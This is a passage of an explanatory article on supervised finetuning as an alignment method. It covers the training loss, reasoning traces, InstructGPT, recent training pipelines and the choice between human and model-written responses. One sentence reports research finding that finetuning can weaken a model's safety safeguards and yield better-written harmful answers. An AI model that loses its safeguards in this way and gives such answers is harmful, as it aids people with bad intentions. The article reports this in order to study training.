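# Supervised finetuning as an alignment method for language models, and what its data should contain

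## How does supervised finetuning align a language model?

Supervised finetuning (SFT) is further training that makes a language model more likely to give particular responses to particular prompts. Developers collect prompts, obtain a good response to each from a person or another model, and train the model to reproduce those responses. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (Phan, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) counts SFT among the most widely used procedures for adapting a pretrained model to a new task or format. Developers also use it for alignment, which means getting a model to behave as the people who build and use it intend. The training procedure is simple, so the results depend heavily on what the responses contain. Researchers have not settled when a response should give only an answer and when it should also give the reasons for it.

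### What a base model does with a question

SFT usually starts from a base model, which is a language model trained only to predict text. The text is split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a passage, the base model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To generate text, a program picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the passage and repeats the process. A base model given a question may not answer it. In the text it was trained on, a question may be followed by its answer or by more questions, as in a list or an exam paper, and the model can continue either way.

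GPT-3, a base model that OpenAI built in 2020, often did so. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives some examples. One prompt asked, in French, for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece, and GPT-3 replied with three more requests for stories. Another asked what a list was for in a short piece of code, and GPT-3 wrote four multiple-choice options without choosing one. The researchers picked these prompts to illustrate the problem, and GPT-3 did answer the code question about half the time. Fortune (2022) reported that GPT-3 could likewise respond to a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old by writing more phrases of the same kind. In Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), Jan Leike, who headed alignment research at OpenAI, explained that GPT-3 was guessing at a pattern,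 as if the request were text on a random web page.

A base model may therefore be able to do a task but not do it when asked. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes its later training as a way to "unlock" abilities that GPT-3 already had but users could draw out only with careful prompts. Its evidence is that the later training used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining, which leaves limited room for teaching new abilities.

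### From a conversation to a sequence of tokens

The unit of SFT data is the prompt-response pair. A short example is the prompt "What color is the sky?" with the response "It is blue." Real prompts can also include instructions from the developer or earlier turns of a conversation.

A language model can only continue a sequence of tokens, so a chat template turns the conversation into one. It puts special marker tokens around each message to show whether the text comes from the user, the assistant or the developer. *Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, which maintains widely used software for language models, compares two chat models built from the same base model, Mistral-7B. One uses instruction markers around each user message, and the other uses a role label in front of every message. Either model would perform much worse with the other's markers. Without the marker that opens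 the assistant's turn, some models continue the user's message instead of replying.

Another marker closes the response. During SFT the model learns to predict this token like any other, and so learns when to stop. Hugging Face's *SFT Trainer*, the documentation for a common training tool, warns that the end marker in the settings must match the one in the template for responses to end properly.

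### The loss, and which tokens count

Training needs a number that measures how far the model is from reproducing the response. For SFT this number, the loss, is the negative sum of the log probabilities of the response tokens:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_t$ is the $t$-th token of the response, $y_{<t}$ is the response tokens before it, and $\theta$ is the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Suppose the response is the three tokens "It", "is" and "blue", and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.693 + 0.223 + 0.105 = 1.02. If training raises the probabilities to 0.9, 0.95 and 0.98, the loss falls to 0.18. Many programs divide the sum by the number of tokens, which turns 1.02 into 0.34 per token.

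Each token's probability is conditional on the correct tokens before it. Even if the model would have begun its own reply with "The", the training step still computes the probability of "is" after "It".

The size of the adjustment for each token depends on the probability the model gave it. A model computes a raw score for every candidate token before turning the scores into probabilities. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning via Selective Critical Token Fine-Tuning* (2025) explains that the upward push on the correct token's score equals one minus its probability. In the example, the push is 0.5 for "It" and only 0.1 for "blue", so tokens that the model already predicts well contribute little to what it learns.

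The loss usually leaves out the prompt. The model can still use the prompt's tokens, but the program gives them zero weight in the loss, which engineers call masking. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives two reasons for masking. A loss on the prompt uses training signal on predicting what users write, and it can lead the model to memorise prompts. In the data that Ouyang and colleagues collected, prompts written by contractors averaged 437 tokens and their responses averaged 38, so a loss over the whole sequence would have put about 92% of the trained tokens in the prompts.

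Masking the prompt is a convention, and some evidence favours relaxing it. Huerta-Enochian and Ko (2024), in *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, varied the weight on prompt tokens for models trained on short responses. Weights between 0.01 and 0.5 worked better on multiple-choice tests and tasks with short outputs, while weights near 1 worked better on tasks with long outputs. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) argues that a model trained with no signal from prompts may struggle with unfamiliar ones, and that full weight on responses may lead it to overfit common response patterns. It proposes adjustable weights for the prompt and the response, which the usual loss sets to 0 and 1.

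### Reasoning traces and stated reasons

A rationale is any text in a training response that gives reasons for the answer. Researchers use the word for two things that work differently.

A reasoning trace, also known as a chain of thought, comes before the answer, often in a separate thinking section. Hugging Face's documentation includes an example from a medical dataset. The prompt describes a patient with sudden weakness in the left arm and leg, a recent long journey and a swollen right leg, and the question is which heart abnormality could explain it all. The response opens with informal reasoning between two thinking markers, followed by the reply to the user.

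A stated reason is part of the reply and is addressed to the user. For example, a refusal may explain why the request is dangerous. Some prompts ask for a reason, such as one that Ouyang and colleagues list as typical of OpenAI's customers, which asks the model to rate how sarcastic a text is from 1 to 10 and give an explanation.

A model writes from left to right, so a trace that comes before an answer can change it, but an explanation that comes after a rating cannot change that rating. Training on the explanation can still affect later behaviour, because it changes the model's parameters. A finding that traces improve accuracy in arithmetic is therefore little reason to expect explained refusals to improve safety.

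Some responses contain both. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) trains a model to judge whether content is safe. Each training response argues that the content is safe, argues that it is unsafe, compares the two arguments and picks the stronger one, then gives a final label with an explanation. Phan and colleagues use "rationale" in another sense, for a reference solution that the model receives as a hint but is not trained to reproduce.

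### What a rationale does to the loss

The loss weights reasoning tokens and answer tokens equally. If a response is only the one-token label "unsafe", all of the training signal falls on that token. With 40 tokens of reasoning before it, the label is 1 of 41 trained tokens, or 2.4%.

Counting tokens exaggerates the effect somewhat, because easy tokens add little to the loss. If the model gives each of the 40 reasoning tokens a probability of 0.95, together they add 2.05 to the loss. A label with a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69, a quarter of the total. But the reasoning also changes how hard the label is to predict. If the trace ends with the conclusion that the content is dangerous, the label is nearly certain by the time the model reaches it, so almost everything the model can learn from the example is in the trace.

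Several groups have changed the loss for this reason. The guardrail framework has separate loss terms for the reasoning, the winner, the final label, the explanation and the fixed formatting, because an error in the label or the explanation matters more than one in the intermediate reasoning. *Rethinking Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Shi, Kou and colleagues, 2025) tested a two-stage method on five small open models, with three mathematics and question-answering datasets and a mixed collection of reasoning problems. The first stage trained the models on the whole response, with tags around the reasoning and the answer, and the second continued training on the answer tokens alone. On a score weighted 70% for accuracy and 30% for correct format, Qwen3-8B rose from 0.767 with ordinary SFT to 0.844, and Qwen2.5-7B rose from 0.759 to 0.805. The three smaller models gained between 0.01 and 0.04. Part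 of the improvement may not come from the changed loss, since the tags alone took Qwen3-8B to 0.802 and the second stage added training after the first had finished.

Shi and colleagues also tried removing the loss on the reasoning entirely. Accuracy rose for most models, but their outputs lost their structure. On a set of school mathematics problems, Qwen3-8B followed the required format 59% of the time, compared with 99.8% when it had trained on the full response. The models were evidently learning something from training on the reasoning tokens, even if it was partly how to structure a response.

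### Imitation without counterexamples

An SFT dataset contains only responses to imitate. It has no examples marked as bad and doesn't show which departures from a response would be serious. When training raises the probability of the correct token, the probabilities of the alternatives have to fall, and how strongly training pushes each one down depends only on how likely it already was. A harmless synonym and a dangerous mistake are therefore pushed down equally if they were equally likely.

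In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes responses to a prompt, a program or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Phan and colleagues describe a common version that compares each score with the average for a group of responses to the same prompt. If two of eight responses are correct and score 1 while the rest score 0, each correct response gets a weight of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. The model thus learns from its own errors, which never appear in SFT data. If all eight responses fail, however, their equal scores provide no training signal. Demonstrations still work in that case because they don't depend on the model finding a good response by itself.

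Supervised finetuning (SFT) can also prepare a model for reinforcement learning. In *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026), for example, SFT teaches a model to put its reasoning trace and answer inside the right tags so that the scoring program can find them.

Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book about RL, claims that SFT teaches form and RL with checkable rewards teaches judgment. Phan and colleagues say more cautiously that SFT can teach a step-by-step style and the conventions of a task, but warn that a model trained on solutions unlike its own reasoning may imitate them superficially or memorise them.

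### What counts as aligned

In the context of SFT data, an aligned assistant follows instructions, declines harmful requests, is honest, and acts on the values its developers intend. SFT can teach these behaviors only through examples, such as a request paired with a response that carries it out, a dangerous request paired with a refusal, or a question paired with an honest admission of doubt.

Ouyang and colleagues defined an aligned model as one that acts on its users' intentions and is helpful, honest and harmless. These aims sometimes conflict, so someone has to decide which one the responses will favour. When collecting training data, Ouyang and colleagues put helpfulness first, even for potentially harmful requests, but in the final evaluation they asked raters to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. The resulting models followed most instructions even where that could do harm,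 and OpenAI called reliable refusal an open research problem. The demonstrations gave the models little guidance on when to refuse, since annotators marked under 1% of the SFT training prompts as having sensitive content.

Honesty is harder to check than the other aims. Ouyang and colleagues pointed out that nobody could compare GPT-3's statements with its beliefs, so they measured whether the statements were true. The responses reflect the values of the people who wrote them and the instructions researchers gave those people, rather than human values in general. OpenAI's contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time when they compared the same outputs.

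### InstructGPT

The best-known early use of SFT for alignment is InstructGPT, a family of models that OpenAI announced in January 2022. OpenAI started from GPT-3 models with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters and trained them in three stages.

OpenAI began with SFT. It hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the data company Scale AI, after a screening test that covered, among other things, how well they recognised sensitive content. The contractors wrote responses to 12,725 training prompts, of which they had written 11,295 themselves and customers had submitted 1,430. There were fewer distinct tasks than prompts, because the researchers made several prompts from a single instruction by changing the examples that went with it. The median response was 18 tokens long for the contractors' prompts and 39 for the customers', which left little room to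 give reasons.

The researchers made 16 passes over this data. The loss on held-out demonstrations began to rise after the first pass, but further passes still improved people's ratings of the model's responses, so a lower SFT loss does not reliably mean a better assistant.

In the second stage, the contractors ranked four to nine model responses to each of about 33,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a reward model to predict the rankings. In the third, the researchers used RL on about 31,000 customer prompts to train the SFT model to produce responses that the reward model scored higher, with a penalty for moving too far from the original SFT model.

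Raters preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. When both models had 175 billion parameters, raters preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 was given a prompt prefix that had won a small contest between two of the researchers. On tasks where the answer should come only from a supplied text, InstructGPT made up information in 21% of cases and GPT-3 in 41%.

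All of these figures are for models that had been through every stage. Raters placed a model trained with SFT alone above GPT-3 with its best prefix. Versions of GPT-3 finetuned on about a million examples from FLAN or T0, two collections of academic language tasks, won only 30% and 27% of comparisons against the SFT model, respectively. For the largest model, SFT took 4.9 petaflop/s-days of computing and RL took 60, compared with 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3. Raters preferred the RL model to the SFT model 73% of the time.

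## Is supervised finetuning still the main alignment method?

In May 2025, Zhu and others called SFT the most applied technique for aligning language models. The claim holds in the sense that nearly every developer that describes its training still uses SFT. How much of a model's aligned behaviour comes from SFT is harder to say, because most models now also go through preference training, RL or both, and the few published measurements vary by behaviour.

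### Current training pipelines

The Allen Institute for AI publishes the training data for its Olmo models along with the models, which makes *Olmo 3* (2025) one of the most detailed accounts of a full training pipeline. The Olmo 3 Think models write a reasoning trace before they answer, and the Olmo 3 Instruct models answer directly. Both go through SFT, then preference training, then RL.

The SFT set for the 7-billion-parameter Think model has 2.27 million examples, about 180 times as many as InstructGPT's. Two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, generated most of the responses. About two-thirds of the examples are mathematics or code, and 4% are about safety.

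Preference training uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, with one marked as better. Olmo 3 uses a common method called direct preference optimization (DPO). Its loss for one pair is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \log\frac{p_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

$y_c$ is the better response, $y_r$ is the worse one, and $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability the model assigned to a response before this stage began. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and the constant $\beta$ limits how far the model drifts from its starting point. The loss falls when the better response gains probability relative to the worse one, so DPO provides the counterexamples that SFT lacks.

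The Olmo researchers built 200,000 such pairs for the Think models. Qwen3 32B wrote the better responses, and a model about fifty times smaller wrote the worse ones. Plain SFT on the better responses alone lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's average score across ten tests from 70.3 to 64.5, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 72.9. The researchers' explanation is that the better responses were weaker than those the model had already trained on, so it had nothing left to gain by imitating them, but it could still learn from the contrast with even worse responses. RL then used about 105,000 prompts in mathematics, coding, instruction following and general chat.

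NVIDIA's pipeline has more stages. In *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), the larger model, Super, goes through two rounds of SFT and then RL. NVIDIA then trains several copies of the resulting model as specialists and combines their abilities in one model. Other companies' models wrote much of the SFT data: Kimi K3 for mathematics and science, DeepSeek V4 Pro for proofs, GLM-5.2 for competitive programming, and models from the Qwen, Kimi and Gemma families for chat. The smaller model, Lightning, gets one round of SFT, followed by RL on tasks with checkable answers. *Trust Region On-Policy Distillation* (2026) used the public SFT data for an earlier NVIDIA model, Nemotron 3 Nano, matched the reported proportions of each subject, and ended up with about 14 million examples, which gives an idea of the scale of such data.

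*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a similar design. DeepSeek trains a separate specialist model for each subject, using SFT and then RL, and uses more than ten of these specialists as teachers for the final model.

*K2-Horizon* (2026), from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, reverses the usual order. For the largest of its six models, the researchers used RL to train five experts, merged their parameters, and then ran SFT to fix the remaining weaknesses. The SFT stage covered 330 billion tokens and took 8.6 days, compared with 4.7 days for RL. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K3 wrote most of the data. The first 280 billion tokens included both correct and incorrect responses, and the researchers trained on the correct ones again at the end. Two mid-sized models in the family had SFT but no RL.

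Some developers use RL sparingly. *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026) limits it to instruction following, after several rounds of SFT and a merge. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes an RL stage after SFT that was short because pretraining had taken most of the computing time, and calls the result preliminary. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) identifies a group of open reasoning models that learn through SFT on a teacher model's reasoning traces, with datasets ranging from about 10,000 to more than a million examples. In alignment research, *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) follows the Olmo 3 recipe with 2.1 million SFT examples and 150,000 preference pairs, but skips RL.

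The clearest exception is the smallest K2-Horizon model, with 0.9 billion parameters, which had no SFT stage. SFT has also become harder to separate from pretraining, since the K2-Horizon pretraining data include 159 gigabytes of instruction-following and similar text. Developers train nearly all openly described models on demonstrations, but no longer always in a stage called SFT or before RL.

### What SFT does for RL

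When SFT comes before RL, it usually teaches the model the right format and manner and gives it a reasonable chance of success at the tasks that follow. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) lists the aims of its SFT stage as task formatting, instruction following and reasoning style. RL then optimizes scores from reward models, answer checkers and completed tasks. In *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), RL starts with checkable tasks, moves on to software engineering, and finishes with human feedback to improve instruction following and general conversation quality.

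The chance of success matters because RL can only reinforce responses that the model produces. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each try, the probability of at least one success in $k$ independent tries is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

Suppose RL samples 16 responses per prompt, as NVIDIA does for Nemotron 3.5 Super. A model that succeeds once in a thousand tries has a 1.6% chance of producing at least one success to reinforce. If SFT raises its success rate to one in ten, the chance rises to 81%.

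Pass@k is the share of problems a model solves at least once in $k$ tries. Researchers use it to tell whether RL has taught a model to solve new problems or made it more reliable at problems it could already solve. *K2-Horizon* reports both effects for an expert model trained on office-style knowledge work. During RL, the model's success rate on a single try rose from 73.3% to 89.3%, while its pass@32 rose from 90.7% to 98.1%. Most of the improvement was therefore in reliability, but RL also enabled the model to solve some tasks that it had previously failed in all 32 tries. The model had no separate SFT stage before RL, although its earlier training included demonstrations of agents at work.

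### When SFT helps or hurts the RL that follows

Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026) review the evidence on combining SFT and RL in *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*. They describe SFT followed by RL as the common approach, but its benefit depends on the model. In one set of experiments on models that take both images and text, SFT helped later RL mainly when the base model was weak, and could do harm when the base model was strong. In other experiments on such models, RL alone could beat several combinations of SFT and RL.

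A likely reason is that a strong model can already produce good responses of its own, and SFT pulls it toward another model's way of writing. *Limite 1B* (2026) alternated between SFT and RL, and found that SFT raised pass@k but could also pull the model away from the responses it had learned through RL. Averaging the model's parameters from before and after SFT gave a better balance.

The length of SFT also matters for RL. Yu and colleagues cite two studies in which checkpoints saved early in SFT were better starting points for RL than later ones. They also warn that the model with the best scores after SFT won't necessarily be the best after RL. Long SFT can concentrate probability on the demonstrated responses and leave fewer alternatives for RL to explore. *Muse Glimmer 30B* used only about one pass over each dataset, compared with 16 for InstructGPT, to preserve variety in the model's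 outputs. Research cited in Yu and colleagues' survey recommends choosing a checkpoint by its loss on held-out data, or by pass@k with a large $k$.

Researchers have also tried to merge SFT and RL into a single stage, and several reported better results than from running them in sequence. According to Yu and colleagues, a later study traced some of those gains to bugs in the training software. Ordinary SFT followed by RL did best once the bugs were fixed.

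Preference training between SFT and RL can also help. In *Olmo 3*, the 7-billion-parameter Think model averaged 71.9 across ten tests after SFT and RL, and 74.1 when DPO came between them. It averaged 72.7 after SFT and DPO without RL. Each result comes from a single run, so the smaller differences may be noise.

Almost all of this evidence comes from reasoning tasks, where a program can often check the answer. It is weak evidence on whether SFT is good preparation for RL on refusals or honesty, where the developer has to decide what counts as a good response.

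### On-policy distillation

SFT gives a model no practice at continuing from its own mistakes. RL provides that practice, but a single score for a response thousands of tokens long gives little information about which parts were good. On-policy distillation trains the model on its own text and scores every token.

The student model writes a response to a prompt. A teacher model then processes the same response and computes the probability that it would have given each token at that point. Training makes a token more likely if the teacher gave it a higher probability than the student did, and less likely if the teacher gave it a lower one. In *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning*, the basic score for a token is

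$$A_t = \log p_T(y_t \mid c_t) - \log p_S(y_t \mid c_t)$$

where $p_T$ and $p_S$ are the teacher's and student's probabilities, $y_t$ is the token and $c_t$ is the prompt plus everything the student has written so far. Suppose the student gave a token a probability of 0.5. If the teacher's probability is 0.8, the score is +0.47. If it is 0.1, the score is −1.61, and if the two models agree, the score is zero. Most of the training signal therefore comes from the places where the student departs from the teacher.

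DeepSeek uses on-policy distillation to combine its specialist models, replacing the RL stage that trained its previous model on a mixture of tasks. Scoring only the tokens the student chose gives a noisy estimate of how the student and teacher differ, and DeepSeek found that this often made training unstable. *DeepSeek-V4* therefore compares the two models' probabilities for every token in the vocabulary at each position.

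NVIDIA's version used about 56,000 prompts over 70 updates, far fewer than the millions of examples common in SFT. Each prompt went to the specialist in its subject. NVIDIA had trained one specialist, an alignment teacher, mainly with RL on human preferences about chat responses. It was the teacher for 20% of the prompts in the first of two stages and 30% in the second. NVIDIA used two stages because some test scores peaked after a few updates and then declined.

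Developers disagree about whether on-policy distillation is the best way to combine specialists. DeepSeek argues that it avoids the loss of performance that often follows merging models' parameters directly. *K2-Horizon* used direct merging for its largest model, which took a few minutes, and found that the merged model kept most of the experts' gains. On a test of banking customer service, though, the merged model scored 19.5, compared with 24.0 for the relevant expert and 11.0 before RL. For its smallest model, *K2-Horizon* used on-policy distillation where the larger ones had SFT.

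On-policy distillation, like SFT on a teacher's responses, passes on behaviour the teacher already has. If a teacher learned through RL to express uncertainty, a student can learn this from the teacher without RL training.

### Which stage produces the aligned behaviour

*Olmo 3* reports scores after each stage, so readers can see when a behaviour appears. The table gives results for the two 32-billion-parameter versions. Higher scores are better, and the chat score reflects how often a judge model preferred the response to a reference response.

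| Test | Think: SFT | Think: DPO | Think: RL | Instruct: SFT | Instruct: DPO | Instruct: RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 64.8 | 65.3 | 83.6 | 92.1 | 88.9 | 89.5 |
| Instruction following (IFBench) | 37.0 | 34.4 | 68.1 | 29.7 | 36.3 | 39.7 |
| Chat (AlpacaEval 2) | 69.1 | 78.6 | 69.1 | 42.2 | 69.7 | 59.8 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 66.2 | 70.7 | 78.1 | 8.2 | 23.3 | 57.9 |

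The Instruct model was safest right after SFT, and the later stages made it slightly less safe. The Think model was much less safe after SFT and improved mainly during a long RL run. Its safety score was still only 68.8 after 750 steps of RL and reached 83.6 after 2,300, even though the RL data had no category for safety prompts. The two models' SFT data differed in more than reasoning traces, so the safety gap between them after SFT isn't good evidence that reasoning traces make a model less safe. DPO improved chat the most in both models, but RL then reversed some or all of those gains.

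SFT had a larger effect on one form of honesty in *K2-Horizon*. One metric in the AA-Omniscience test measures how often a model avoids giving a wrong answer when it doesn't know the right one. On this metric, the largest model scored 15.1 before RL, 34.9 after the researchers merged the RL experts, and 74.7 after the final SFT stage. Its accuracy fell slightly in that last stage, from 24.5 to 23.0, so the model improved by withholding wrong answers rather than by learning more right ones.

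These results don't support a general claim that SFT, or any other stage, contributes most to alignment. They also understate the role of RL, because SFT on model-generated responses can pass on behaviour that first emerged through RL in another model. For example, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash generated most of the SFT data for K2-Horizon, and DeepSeek had used RL to train the specialist models behind DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

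The order of the stages also affects the scores. A late stage can get credit for bringing out something an earlier one taught, and later training may remove a behaviour that appeared early. To measure SFT's contribution properly, researchers would have to train the same model with and without it while keeping the rest of the pipeline fixed, which is expensive at this scale.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google disclose much less about how they train their current models than Olmo 3's developers do. Anthropic has described some of its alignment data, but outsiders cannot examine these companies' models after each training stage, as they can with Olmo 3. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much of the aligned behaviour of the most widely used assistants comes from SFT.

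## Who should write the responses?

People wrote InstructGPT's demonstrations, while other models wrote most of the SFT data for Olmo 3 and K2-Horizon. A developer can also collect responses from the model it is training. On reasoning tasks, a model usually learns more from model-written responses than from human ones, apparently because they are closer to what it would have written. Training a model on its own fresh responses does the least damage to its existing abilities. But any model that writes training data can pass on traits the developer didn't intend, sometimes through text that shows no sign of them.

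### People

*OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) presents one of the largest public sets of human demonstrations. More than 13,500 volunteers contributed to its 161,443 messages, which span 35 languages and include 69,614 assistant replies. Each conversation is a tree in which one volunteer writes an opening prompt, several others reply as the assistant, and more volunteers continue from those replies. *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (Schaffelder and Gatt, 2025) uses Dolly, a simpler set from the software company Databricks. Dolly has about 15,000 human-written responses to prompts that range from factual questions to creative writing.

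The main drawback of having people write the responses is the labour. OpenAssistant's volunteers completed over 625,000 writing, labelling and ranking tasks, and replying as the assistant often meant doing research first. *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation* (2025) reports that reasoning is especially slow and expensive for people to write out. The paper also describes refining a set of human-written solutions over several rounds, but the base model trained on them, Qwen2.5-32B, still did not start to reason at length.

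Writers also disagree, and SFT reproduces the disagreement. If seven out of ten writers refuse a borderline request and three help with it, the loss is lowest when the model refuses 70% of the time, which may not be what any of the writers wanted. Developers can reduce the problem by giving writers guidelines or by choosing among their responses. For example, OpenAssistant's guidelines asked for polite, concise and safety-aware replies, and its volunteers ranked the replies to each prompt. The project merged conflicting rankings with a variant of Tideman's method, a voting rule that compares candidates in pairs and gives priority to the largest majorities.

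A vote reflects only the views of the people who take part. Kilcher and colleagues report that 89.1% of OpenAssistant's contributors identified as male and that their median age was 26, although the survey had only 270 respondents, recruited through the project's chat server. A few very active volunteers wrote much of the data.

### Teacher models

Early efforts to replace human writers used Self-Instruct, in which people write a few example instructions and a model follows their pattern to invent new tasks, which it then answers. *Large Language Model Instruction Following* (2023), a survey, notes that such data is varied but noisy, with incoherent instructions and made-up facts. The best-known dataset of this kind is Alpaca. *Building Instruction-Tuning Datasets from Human-Written Instructions with Open-Weight Large Language Models* (Ma, Mizuki and colleagues, 2025) lists it as having 52,002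 examples, with both the prompts and the responses from OpenAI's GPT-3.5.

At first, human-written data compared well with model-generated data. *Under the Surface* (2024) trained Llama 2 on 10,000 examples from each of several datasets, and Dolly, which was written by people, gave better results than either Self-Instruct's data or a cleaned version of Alpaca. The datasets also had different prompts, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of who wrote the responses.

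Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, tested what a weaker model learns from finetuning on a stronger model's responses. They collected ChatGPT's responses from public sources, including about 50,000 conversations that users had shared online, and finetuned models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens. Crowdworkers rated about 70% of the best model's responses as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. On Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, the same training lowered the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model's score from 20 to 15, while ChatGPT scored 31.

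The students had mostly learned ChatGPT's style. On prompts that ChatGPT answered with a list, the original LLaMA also used a list 13% of the time, and the student trained on the most data did so 81% of the time. The share of responses in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. Crowdworkers without expertise or much time could easily mistake this confidence for accuracy.

Narrower training worked much better. About 6,000 ChatGPT-written questions and answers in the style of Natural Questions raised the 13-billion-parameter model's score from 20 to 27. The student models also learned ChatGPT's way of declining questionable requests and produced less toxic text. This is useful for alignment, since a refusal depends more on manner than on knowledge. But Gudibande and colleagues warn that a student also inherits its teacher's weaknesses and biases, and that training it to state facts it does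 not know may teach it to guess.

Teachers have improved much since then. Ma and colleagues took about 450,000 prompts that people had typed into chatbots and replaced the original responses, which came from models available in 2023, with responses from Llama-3.1-405B. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades conversations from 1 to 10, Llama-3.1-8B scored 4.15 when finetuned on the best of the old responses and 6.82 when finetuned on the new ones. Some of that gain may again come from style, because Gudibande and colleagues found that GPT-4 rated imitation models as highly as the crowdworkers did.

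The same experiments suggest that people should still write the prompts. With Gemma-2-27B as the teacher and 200,000 examples in each set, the student scored 6.50 with human-written prompts and 5.82 with model-written ones. Generating Gemma's responses to all 450,000 prompts took a single GPU, so a developer who already has the prompts needs little compute to get a teacher's responses. A small amount of fully human data may also be worth paying for. *A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way* (2024) gradually replaced human examples with synthetic ones and found that replacing the last 10% often hurt performance more than replacing the first 90%.

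### Human and model responses to the same prompts

In *I Learn Better If You Speak My Language*, Ren, Wu and Liu (2024) trained Mistral-7B on the same 1,000 school mathematics problems with either the dataset's human-written solutions or new ones from GPT-4. Its accuracy rose from 41.3% before training to 43.4% with the human solutions and 59.7% with GPT-4's. The gap was smaller for Llama-2-13B, which scored 36.4% with the human solutions and 42.8% with GPT-4's.

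Training on GPT-4's solutions was also better for the model's other abilities. When Ren and colleagues trained Mistral on algebra instead, its accuracy on the school problems fell to 26.4% with human solutions and rose to 55.3% with GPT-4's.

An obvious explanation is that GPT-4 writes out more steps. But when the researchers had GPT-4 expand the human algebra solutions into detailed steps, the student reached only 22.3%, compared with 30.2% for GPT-4's ordinary solutions, which were about a third shorter. They attribute the difference to familiarity, which they measure by perplexity:

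$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right)$$

Perplexity is the exponential of the SFT loss per token. A perplexity of 7 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if choosing among seven equally likely tokens. Schaffelder and Gatt measured Llama-3.1-8B's perplexity on responses to Dolly's prompts. The median was 1.32 for the model's own responses, 2.60 for those of other models of similar size, and 7.04 for human-written ones.

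Familiarity to the student model can matter more than correctness. *Shape of Thought* (2025) found that model-written reasoning that ended in a wrong answer could train a student better than correct human reasoning. Paraphrasing the human reasoning to sound more like the model also helped. In *Hint Tuning* (2026), a model learned more from its own reasoning traces than from those of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model.

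A model's own responses can be bad training data even though they are familiar to it. *Learning What vs. Learning How* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter agent on demonstrations of 107 tasks, either its own or those of a 32-billion-parameter teacher. All the demonstrations passed the same automatic check. On a test that used different software tools, the agent scored 63.5 without training on demonstrations, 52.5 after training on its own and 70.2 after training on the teacher's. Its own demonstrations had a median of 17 steps, compared with 4 for the teacher's, so they probably taught the agent to take unnecessary steps.

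The advantage of model-written responses also depends on the task. *Efficient Response Generation Strategy Selection for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2025) confirmed the advantage for mathematics. But on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible ending to a passage, Mistral scored 77.2% after training on the correct labels alone and 66.2% after training on GPT-4's responses. None of these comparisons measured honesty or the quality of refusals.

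Model-written data also makes a student's writing more uniform. Schaffelder and Gatt found that models' responses to Dolly's prompts were three times as long as people's but less varied in vocabulary. Students kept more variety when trained on several teachers than on one, and kept the most when trained on human responses. Training on either human or model-written responses could weaken a safety-trained model's safeguards, but the harmful answers tended to be better written after training on model-written responses, and so potentially more useful to someone with bad intentions.

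### The model's own responses

When a model writes its own training responses, developers usually filter them by rejection sampling. The model writes several responses to each prompt, a program or a judge model checks them, and only the good ones go into the SFT data. Training on every response would reinforce the model's mistakes along with its successes.

In *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026), the base model solved 959 of the 1,076 training puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, and the researchers kept the reasoning traces that reached correct answers. The other 117 puzzles contributed no traces, so the method leaves out the problems the model most needs to learn. Checking only the answers also keeps some traces with bad reasoning. When a model later read 1,144 of the traces in full, it removed 16, including seven that contained contradictions.

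Rejection sampling uses computing time instead of paid writers, but it requires a reliable way to recognise a good response, which is harder to find for refusals than for puzzles.

### Forgetting and on-policy data

Finetuning a model on one task can make it worse at others. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) tested how much this depends on the source of the responses. They took four chat models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and trained each on one of three tasks: following precise instructions, multiple-choice general knowledge, or an arithmetic game called Countdown. They measured the average fall in accuracy on tasks the models had not been trained on, including two safety tests.

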